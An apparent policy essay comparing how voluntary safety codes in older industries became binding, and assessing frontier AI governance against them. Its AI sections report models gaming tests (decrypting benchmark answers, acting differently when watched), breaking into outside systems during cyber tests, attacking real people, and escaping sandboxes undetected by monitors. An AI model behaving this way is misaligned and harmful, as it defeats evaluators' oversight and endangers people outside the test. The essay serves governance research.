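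Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

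## What made codification succeed in these cases

In the seven older industries, some part of each code became a standard, a contract term or law between 0 and 37 years after the code was written.

| Case | Trigger | Code | Codification | Years between | Who verifies | Sanction | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Public distrust, then Bhopal (1984) | 1988 in the US; Security Code 2002 | Main code never; similar federal security rule, 2007 to 2023 | 5 (security only) | Auditors the company chooses | Removal from the association | Fewer accidents at first; no extra cut in pollution |
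| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island (1979) | Training accreditation, 1983 | Federal training rule, 1993 | 10 | INPO and an accrediting board | Peer pressure, dearer insurance | Much better performance, cause unclear |
| Electric grid | Blackout of 1965 | 1968 | Statute, 2005 | 37 | Regional bodies under NERC | Fines | Fewer failures caused by trees; overall effect unmeasured |
| Securities | Depression, dishonest rivals | 1937 | Statute, 1938 | 1 | FINRA's examiners | Fines, expulsion | No overall measure; missed the Nasdaq pricing convention |
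| Payment cards | Fraud, overlapping rules | 2004 | Contract, 2004; state laws from 2007 | 0 | Hired assessors, or the shop itself | Fines, loss of card payments | No independent estimate; thieves breached certified firms |
| Biosafety | Fears about gene splicing | 1975 | Grant condition, 1976 | 1 | The institution's own committee | Loss of grants | No reliable infection rates |
| DNA screening | Synthetic poliovirus (2002), smallpox DNA order (2006) | 2009 | ISO standard, 2024; grant condition, 2026 | 15 and 17 | NIST, under the 2026 policy | Buyers lose grants | 36 of 38 providers failed a difficult test in 2024 |

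Codification was quick where a code's sponsor already controlled something others needed. NIH was funding the research when it issued its Guidelines, and the card networks decided which shops could take cards. The SEC backed the securities dealers. Utilities had no comparable sponsor and had to wait for Congress.

A long wait before codification can have some value. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford sees voluntary trials as a step towards workable law and gives early aviation as an example. NERC had tested standards ready when Congress acted in 2005, but a trial doesn't need to last 37 years.

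### Becoming binding and reducing harm

Making a code binding and making people safer are separate achievements, and either can happen without the other. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents in the 1990s, when members still graded themselves and no law had adopted the code. INPO's evaluations and ratings have never become law either. PCI DSS binds almost every shop that takes cards, but no independent study shows that it has reduced breaches. The grid provides modest evidence that a code can be both binding and effective, since trees now seldom cause outages on the major lines that the mandatory standards cover.

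Comparative studies often examine either why an industry adopted rules or how well the rules worked, but not both. In *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, Omarova (2011) examines why nuclear and chemical companies decided to regulate themselves, but expressly leaves aside whether their programmes met their goals. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US security rules in several industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, payment cards and health care. They found too little public data to say which approach produced the best security, but they did find that compliance suffered when a regime lacked adequate institutional capacity, clear requirements, verification or enforcement.

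### A disaster that implicates the whole industry

Three Mile Island, Bhopal and the 1965 blackout each damaged trust in a whole industry, and a code or a new industry body followed within about four years. The other four industries had no comparable accident, which shows that an industry can write a code, and have it codified, without a disaster. Biologists and DNA companies acted on forecasts, and the card networks were responding to steady fraud losses. The securities dealers had lived through a crash, but they were also trying to stop rivals from undercutting them.

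A disaster may also fail to produce a code. Omarova asks why the 2008 financial crisis did not lead banks to police one another's risks, as Three Mile Island had led nuclear operators to do. Banks varied enormously in size and business, and the public put little direct pressure on them to watch for threats to the whole financial system. The largest banks could also expect a government rescue. A nuclear operator could not, nor could it cheaply move its reactor to a country with laxer rules.

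The 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico may have been a far worse environmental disaster than Three Mile Island, but Omarova doubted that it would soon change how oil companies saw their responsibilities, partly because the world had few affordable alternatives to oil. Companies seem to change when they expect the next accident to threaten their survival, and even a terrible accident does not always create that expectation.

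### A gatekeeper able to exclude

The condition that best fits the record of codification is an enforcer that can withhold something participants need. Card networks can cut off a shop, FINRA can expel a brokerage, and NIH can withdraw grants. Nuclear operators depend on a mutual insurer that reads INPO's reports. The DNA code gained little force until the US government decided to restrict which suppliers its grant holders could use. The chemical association could withhold only membership, and its main code never bound outsiders.

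The grid is the clearest exception, since contracts bound only the utilities that signed them and it took a statute to bind the rest.

A gatekeeper will enforce the rules that suit it, whether or not they do the most good. The card networks pushed shops to protect magnetic-stripe card data while American banks went on issuing cards that were easy to copy. Private governance also faces legal limits, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust as the main one, because competitors who jointly shut out a firm can look very much like a cartel.

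### Third-party verification

Outside checks have been less effective than their reputation suggests. Two studies found no measurable benefit from requiring chemical companies to hire auditors, and assessors certified Heartland several times while its web form had a serious flaw. Mitch and colleagues report that independent tests of the scanning tools used to check PCI DSS compliance found that some missed known weaknesses. As a result, companies sometimes received certificates despite significant security problems.

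The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It does not compare members with other companies, so the figures can't show whether the audits helped.

INPO worked even though the nuclear industry pays for it and lends it many of its inspectors, which counts against the idea that independence matters most. But nuclear operators stood to lose from one another's negligence, while the dealers on NASD's committees gained from one another's wide spreads. Independence is therefore most useful where the industry profits from the misconduct, though an outsider who checks only paperwork adds little whether or not it does.

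*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) suggests a further layer of checking for AI, in which accreditation bodies make sure certifiers apply standards consistently. That could catch a poor scanning tool, but it would not help if the standard itself tested for the wrong things, as arguably happened when Responsible Care's auditors certified management systems.

### A credible backstop

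Omarova reports a broad consensus that self-regulation needs government enforcement behind it. King and Lenox reached a compatible conclusion in their study of Responsible Care. Payment cards are the main exception, because the networks could enforce their rules by contract with very little help from the state.

Some of the backstops existed for years before anyone used them, including the SEC's power over NASD and FERC's power to order rules on winter preparation. A backstop also needs staff. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of federal investigators for health-data privacy fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and was 60 at one point, while complaints rose substantially.

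The type of power a regulator has also matters, because the power to stop a firm from operating is likely to motivate executives more than the power to begin writing a rule. Speakers at the workshops that Narayanan and colleagues describe said that a new rule from the US workplace safety regulator can take 10 to 12 years. A chief executive can reasonably leave a threat that distant to a successor. The NRC, by contrast, could order Peach Bottom to shut down.

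### Practices concrete enough to inspect

The electric grid's rules on keeping trees away from power lines and the payment card industry's ban on storing security codes are easy to check, and both became binding. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a vaguer code on pollution, which never became law.

Nuclear training is a partial exception. The federal rule requires a method for designing courses but specifies little of their content. The rule works because the NRC can rely on INPO's experienced accreditors to judge whether a plant has used the method well, which makes a vague rule easier to enforce.

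Detailed rules go out of date. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Some plants said the guidance no longer applied to them. Concrete wording also makes a practice easier to enforce without ensuring that it is the right one. PCI DSS, for example, specified encryption on public networks while thieves were stealing card numbers from private ones.

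### Few and similar members

The nuclear industry is the best example of codification where few firms had to comply, but the number of firms explains little about codification elsewhere. NASD had thousands of member firms, and PCI DSS applies to an enormous number of very different businesses. However, a small group wrote PCI DSS, so having few authors may matter more than having few firms that must comply.

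Scholars disagree on how to classify the chemical industry. Omarova argues that Responsible Care arose partly because chemical companies depend on one another, buying each other's products and forming alliances. Others blame the program's weak results on differences among its members. Both views may be right, because firms can have enough in common to agree on a code but too little to enforce it. But a condition is hard to test if it can explain either outcome.

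Close-knit groups are not always a good thing for the public, either, as Nasdaq's market makers showed.

### Airlines and shared safety data

US airlines have a successful safety programme that has remained largely voluntary. Pilots and other staff report mistakes, including their own, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally does not punish honest errors reported this way. Airlines also analyse recordings from ordinary flights to find risky patterns, such as landing approaches that are too fast. A shared system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), combines data from many operators. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together the government, airlines, manufacturers and unions, uses such evidence to choose remedies.

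The team reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Its work can't account for the whole fall, because in the same years the FAA required better equipment to warn pilots when they were flying too close to the ground. The programme also has a strong backstop, since an airline can't fly without the FAA's permission.

Business aviation takes part in the same data system, ASIAS, but contributes much less. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that ASIAS held about 12,000 voluntary reports from business operators and data from about 17,000 general aviation flights. Airlines had supplied more than ten times as many reports and data from many millions of flights. This fits the idea that a few large, similar firms cooperate more readily, since some business operators have only one aircraft. But airlines also fly far more often and can afford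 staff to run a reporting programme.

Sharing data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, although the FAA already had records of thousands of close approaches between helicopters and airliners there. The FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* lists airports with charted helicopter routes among the topics of a meeting with airlines.

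### What comparative scholars conclude

The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) recommends the airline model for AI, including its principle that companies should not compete on safety. Simpson and colleagues draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and conclude that voluntary initiatives can use companies' expertise and resources well. They address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they do not expect industry to manage without them. Their choice of industries makes an optimistic conclusion more likely, because aviation and nuclear power both had powerful licensing authorities and are among the best-known successes.

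Mueller and Yoo (2025) make the most ambitious case for private standards in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They accept that private standards are a "second-best" solution, which isn't binding and which industry may capture. But they argue that governments should compare standards with regulation as it really works, not with an ideal that no institution could reach. On that basis they prefer standards, because technical experts help write them and because standards adapt faster and cross borders more easily.

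The seven industries give limited support to Mueller and Yoo's conclusion, though their framing of the question is fair. They mostly compare private standards with traditional government regulation, but the industries' codes more often became a mix of the two, as with FINRA, which the SEC oversees. ISO's standards for laboratories and DNA came from the kind of consensus process they favour, and neither has much force by itself.

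Mueller and Yoo also rely on the success of standards in digital technology, but companies had their own reasons to follow many of those standards. A company that ignored the internet's basic communication rules, for example, could not connect to anyone. Following a safety standard means spending money partly for the benefit of strangers, so experience with internet protocols is a poor guide to whether companies will obey a safety standard that nobody enforces.

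New industries sometimes want safety standards for the more selfish reason that they can't grow without them. By 2007 US engineers were writing a standard for hydrogen pipelines because the lack of one was holding the industry back. When fracking spread across the United States in the 2000s, some local governments banned it. Others allowed it and later adopted many of the American Petroleum Institute's standards, which drillers were already following and which gave officials a ready-made alternative to a ban.

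*Repurposing the Wheel*, by Narayanan and colleagues, draws mostly practical lessons from 2022 workshops on banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. It recommends that regulators match testing to the risk and retest systems after they change. Small firms may need help to comply, which the US workplace safety regulator offers without penalising those that ask. The workshops also covered LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings that developers have adopted widely in North America. LEED probably succeeded partly because owners can advertise the certificate to tenants, a private benefit that most safety codes lack.

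### Selection bias and the codes that stalled

All of these comparisons start with codes that became well known, often because they led to a standard or a law. Suppose that *a* codified codes had a government backstop, and that *b* stalled codes had one too. The share of codes with a backstop that became codified is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Studying only the successes shows how many codes with a backstop succeeded, but not how many failed. If six succeeded, that could be every code with a backstop, or only one in ten if another 54 failed. Researchers would also need the success rate for codes without a backstop before they could say that it made a difference.

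Delmas and Keller counted more than 500 voluntary programmes in Europe and the United States, so seven cases are a very small sample. If environmental codes arise only in industries the public distrusts, as Nash found, even the full set of codes is unrepresentative of industry in general. Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of six conditions, which can be met or unmet in 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, combinations.

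Codes that stalled or gave way to law, such as the one for fire hydrants, provide a partial check. In 1904, fire crews from other cities came to help Baltimore and found that their hoses did not fit its hydrants. The country had more than 600 kinds of hose coupling. The National Fire Protection Association and the federal standards bureau, now NIST, backed a national standard, but a century later only 18 of 48 large cities in a survey had hydrants that met it. The code followed a disaster, and anyone with a gauge could check a hydrant, but no gatekeeper or national regulator made cities replace hydrants that worked with their own hoses.

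The Comics Code lasted longer than most self-regulatory schemes. American publishers adopted it in 1954, after Senate hearings on violent comic books. Reviewers read each issue before publication, and many distributors refused to carry comics without the code's seal. The scheme therefore had a small group of similar members, checks on every product and an effective gatekeeper. Then specialist shops began selling comics without asking for the seal, and the last big publishers dropped the code in 2011. The Cato Institute uses the Comics Code to argue that such schemes collapse when consumers don't want them. Weak demand may explain why few readers missed the code, but not why it survived for more than fifty years. The distributors' control over sales explains that better. Their loss of control shows that a gatekeeper's power lasts only as long as firms have no other way to reach customers.

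Government rules can also replace a code instead of strengthening it. US oil producers once relied on self-regulation to control pollution from brine, the salty water that comes up with oil. Omarova cites a history by Hugh Gorman in which the industry came to accept federal environmental regulation as a "logical way" to meet the public's expectations. This replacement counts as a failure of codification, but it may have been a better result for people who lived near the wells.

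These three cases weaken the claim that a disaster, inspectable rules or a small membership is enough. They are more consistent with the idea that someone must be able to exclude or compel firms, although the brine case shows that a government with that power may prefer to write its own rules. They provide little evidence about third-party verification, since even the comic book reviewers worked for the publishers' own association.

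Three more cases don't remove the bias, because people remember these codes too. A better test would start from a list such as Nash's table of US trade associations' environmental codes and trace what happened to each one. Even that would leave out industries that never wrote a code, such as the banks that Omarova studied after 2008.

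## Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

Lessons from older industries apply to frontier AI only to the extent that it resembles those industries. Critics have made this objection most strongly against comparisons with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison and lists the usual objections: AI has uses across the whole economy, unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one; software is hard to detect; private groups do much of the research; experts disagree about the risks; and the technology develops quickly and unpredictably.

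Most of these objections concern weapons and treaties, so they have less force against a comparison with nuclear power, a largely private industry with safety inspectors. Hatz also defends comparing unlike things, because doing so can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a good reason to study the precedents, but a government deciding whether to copy INPO or FINRA has to know whether AI lacks the specific conditions that made those bodies work.

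### Measurement

Checking a shop for stored security codes or a power line for overgrown trees is simple, but nobody has an equally direct way to check that an AI model is safe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by former AI officials of the National Security Agency and NIST, finds "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon score near the maximum on a benchmark, which then no longer distinguishes between them. Results often lack uncertainty estimates, and a certificate can go out of date when the model changes. Assessors in older industries also missed problems, as at Heartland, but they could usually agree afterwards on what they should have looked for.

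Models can also game the tests. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). During a cybersecurity test that the AI Security Institute had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside server to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

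The bigger safety worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Models sometimes seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, while the previous version's barely changed. The experiment was a couple of days' work and used a single task. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects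 that the company said little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Newer Claude models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by two OpenAI researchers (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose, whether correctly or incorrectly, did.

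Product testers have faced this problem before. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. AI developers can similarly monitor their models in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining this monitoring with fixed tests and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each method has shortcomings.

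A failed test is more informative than a passed one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of the institute's cyber tests, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In re-creations of the test, the model often decided on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. AI tests can therefore give a regulator good grounds to stop a release, but they are a weak basis for a safe harbour, which depends on trusting a pass.

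### Speed

On 9 September 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported the release of Claude Mythos 5.1. Version 5.2 followed two months later. At that rate, 18 versions would come out while ISO developed a standard over its full 36 months, though many would be small updates. About two would come out even during the sixteen-week procedure for adopting an outside document. Research findings go out of date just as quickly. Four days before testing Fable 5.2, peralice reported that models often keep cheating when a test is obvious.

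*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi, draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards and concludes that formal bodies should not try to write the newest rules. A shipping container standard can specify the container's dimensions and strength, and a manufacturer needs little else. An AI standard can require a developer to test its model, but the right tests change too fast for a committee to specify them.

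Roberts and Ziosi therefore propose leaving "leading-edge" details, such as test methods, to faster intermediaries, including AI safety institutes and industry consortia. ISO and similar bodies would standardise "trailing-edge" matters that experts largely agree on, such as how a company should organise its risk management. A general standard could then require tests, and an intermediary's specification could describe them.

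Roberts and Ziosi also considered replacing ISO altogether, as newer organisations did for internet standards. But companies need more outside pressure to adopt safety standards than internet standards, and ISO's reputation and certification system can help supply it. ISO could instead use its faster procedures more often, but Roberts and Ziosi argue that these are still slow compared with AI development and involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to get the standards they want.

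The proposal's case study was bias in language models, where people disagree about values as well as facts, so the results may not fully apply to weapons or cyberattacks. Under the proposal, formal standards bodies would handle management systems, but auditing such systems made no measurable difference in the chemical industry. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from intermediaries that lack ISO's procedural safeguards.

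Still, slow rules can work alongside faster ones. In nuclear training, for example, the NRC leaves the details to INPO. The speed of AI development is a strong argument against sending technical details through ISO, but a weak one against a lasting legal duty to test.

### Learning from accidents

In most of the older industries, rules became binding after serious harm that society survived. For example, the 2003 blackout led to the grid statute, and the 2001 anthrax letters led to the registration of laboratories with dangerous microbes. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to make rules in response.

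Smaller incidents may teach it first, as near misses do in aviation. Suppose each serious AI incident has a probability *q* of being irreversible. The chance of getting through *k* incidents without an irreversible one is

(1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If *q* is 1 per cent, the chance is 61 per cent for 50 incidents and 37 per cent for 100. The outcome then depends on how much people learn from each incident, and *q* may rise as models become more capable.

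Anthropic and the AI Security Institute did learn from the break-ins of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had entered outside systems. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts the first search had missed, then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how its tests were designed before resuming most of them about two months later.

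Those responses came quickly once people knew what had happened. But Anthropic's fourth case dated from January and went unnoticed for seven months, while a gas leak would be noticed much sooner. Some AI incidents may stay hidden unless someone searches for them, and a model that is good at concealing its actions will produce few visible incidents. Developers could learn a lot about securing test environments from the incidents they find, but little about deception. The political effect has also been limited so far, since the main federal response to the break-ins was a set of promises.

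Biologists and DNA companies set rules without waiting for a disaster, but doing so is harder unless someone is ready to enforce them, as NIH was for the biologists.

### Insurers, cloud providers and buyers

Nuclear operators depend on a mutual insurer that reads INPO's reports, and shops depend on the card networks to take card payments. Nobody holds comparable power over AI developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers' goodwill. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute, the first time it had bypassed it, according to Jones.

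Insurance is the best-studied substitute. A company that could cause more harm than it could ever pay for has too little reason to be careful, a problem that economists call judgment-proofness. If a disaster has probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, society's expected loss is *pH*. A company with assets *A* expects to lose at most

*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

Suppose a disaster would cause $2 trillion of harm and the company responsible has $200 billion in assets. A safeguard that lowers the probability of the disaster by one percentage point is worth $20 billion to society but only $2 billion to the company. If the company had to buy insurance for more than its own assets, its premium would reflect more of the harm. An insurer could also inspect the company, or refuse to cover it until it improved. But insurance creates moral hazard too, because a company that can pass its losses to an insurer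 has less reason to avoid them.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh that moral hazard. Insurers have sometimes audited their customers and spread safer practices, but they have also underpriced risks to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than an AI company's customers, because the market does least to discourage those.

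Getting this benefit from frontier AI would take a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout wants the law to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, for the few major developers, and to ban "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to cover only itself.

This is a sensible design, but governments would still have to pass a statute for it to work. A mutual with a handful of members would also struggle to absorb a trillion-dollar loss. It would have to base its premiums on few past losses and the same unreliable tests that everyone else uses. The mutual might do more good by inspecting its members than by paying their claims.

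Cloud providers rent out the computing power that many developers need, so they could refuse to serve a developer that had no outside audit, but they have stronger reasons to keep the customer. A provider that cut off a developer would lose the revenue to a rival, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in leading developers. Google develops its own models in its own data centres. Card networks had more reason to enforce their rules, because the banks that issued their cards were already paying for much of the fraud. Cloud providers could discipline a small developer much more easily than one of the largest, whose models matter most.

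Governments are a more promising gatekeeper. *Governing AI Without Agencies* suggests requiring developers to meet benchmarks to win government contracts. NIH used its grants in much the same way, but universities needed those grants more than AI developers with large private sales need government contracts. An agency that wants the best model may also overlook a poor safety result.

Private buyers are too scattered to make AI developers get certified. A dominant retailer can make its suppliers get certified because it buys so much of what they sell. Roberts and Ziosi note that AI models serve so many sectors that buying power is widely dispersed.

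### Rivalry and antitrust law

Nuclear operators with regional monopolies lost little by helping one another. AI developers, by contrast, compete for customers, staff and investors, and a company that delays a model for safety may lose its lead. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging companies to deploy immature systems sooner. Races between closely matched rivals are especially risky.

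Securities dealers and power generators compete, as AI developers do, but they follow common rules because the law requires it. The grid's voluntary rules weakened once utilities began competing. Competition among AI developers is therefore a stronger argument against copying INPO, which relies on cooperation, than against creating a body with compulsory membership.

Antitrust law makes voluntary cooperation even harder. If the leading developers agreed to slow their releases, or to refuse business to a company that failed a test, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. *Governing AI Without Agencies* recommends transparent procedures, due process and careful limits on the information that members share. Those precautions should be enough for most safety standards and incident reports. An agreement to pause development would restrict what customers could buy, so companies would be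 unwise to sign one without legal protection. Congress could provide that protection, within the limits that courts set on private bodies that exercise public power.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and no regulator can recall the copies. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost equalled the best American models.

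A regulator that binds only American developers may delay the spread of a dangerous AI capability but not prevent it. A delay of several months helps in cybersecurity, because software companies can use it to fix flaws that the new models find. It helps less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

The US market gives an American regulator some influence abroad. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many countries rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. But a government that builds a model for its own military does not need to sell it to Americans. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

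Shutting out foreign models would also have a downside. Kahn's newsletter links to a report that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight off an AI attack because the safeguards on American models interfered. Of the older industries, DNA synthesis has the most similar problem, since an attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen.

### Models used only inside the developer

FINRA and the DNA screening code mainly govern how companies deal with customers. An AI model can do harm before it has any customers. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding weaknesses in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, so that it could post a result on the public website GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and developed new safeguards. The review that Hassabis proposed, shortly before public release, would miss this kind of harm.

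Nuclear plants and high-containment laboratories are better precedents here, because their inspectors examine the work itself. AI developers have begun to allow something similar. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims, such as that monitoring covers every internal use of the company's models and that it would detect a model operating on its own without permission. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot.

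These evaluators will have a difficult job because developers often build the monitors from their own internal models. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3-Codex helped debug the systems used to evaluate them.

The AI Security Institute has also tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. According to 凤凰网, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties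 that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Test results as state secrets

The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA's examiners have never had to handle findings that were themselves valuable to national security. A test of a frontier model might produce a working cyberattack or instructions for a weapon. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. The public might learn little about its findings if intelligence agencies controlled it, but if it avoided sensitive subjects, an adversary might discover a dangerous ability first.

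Nuclear and chemical plants also keep security details from the public, and INPO does not publish its ratings. An AI testing body could announce whether a model had passed and withhold the dangerous details.

Secrecy would still reduce the pressure on developers. Pate's letter about Peach Bottom was effective partly because the company's directors and insurer could read it. An AI company's directors and insurer might not have clearance to read a classified finding. Secrecy may also fail. Hatz cites a history of the Manhattan Project by Ord, who argues that key AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos.

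### Which differences matter most

A difference weakens the precedents most if it removes something they relied on and no law can restore it.

| Rank | Difference | What AI governance lacks as a result | Could a law supply it? |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measurement | A pass that people can trust | No, it needs research |
| 2 | Irreversible harm | The chance to fix a bad rule after a disaster | No |
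| 3 | Foreign and open-weight models | Control over everyone who could cause the harm | Only in part |
| 4 | Leverage | A party that can shut a developer out | Yes |
| 5 | Internal use | A check that comes before the danger | Yes |
| 6 | Rivalry and antitrust | Voluntary cooperation | Yes, by compelling it |
| 7 | Secrecy | Findings that others can act on | In part |
| 8 | Speed | Technical rules from formal standards bodies | Largely, by relying on faster bodies |

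Measurement ranks first because almost every way of enforcing a code depends on it. Insurers need it to set premiums, and courts need it to decide whether a company deserves a safe harbour. It ranks above irreversibility because a reliable test could stop a dangerous model before the first disaster.

The presence of a gatekeeper best explained which codes became binding, but leverage ranks only fourth because Congress has created that power before, for securities dealers in 1938 and for the electric grid in 2005. The lower half of the ranking is less certain. Someone who expects the first AI disaster to begin inside a developer, before any release, could reasonably move internal use up to third.
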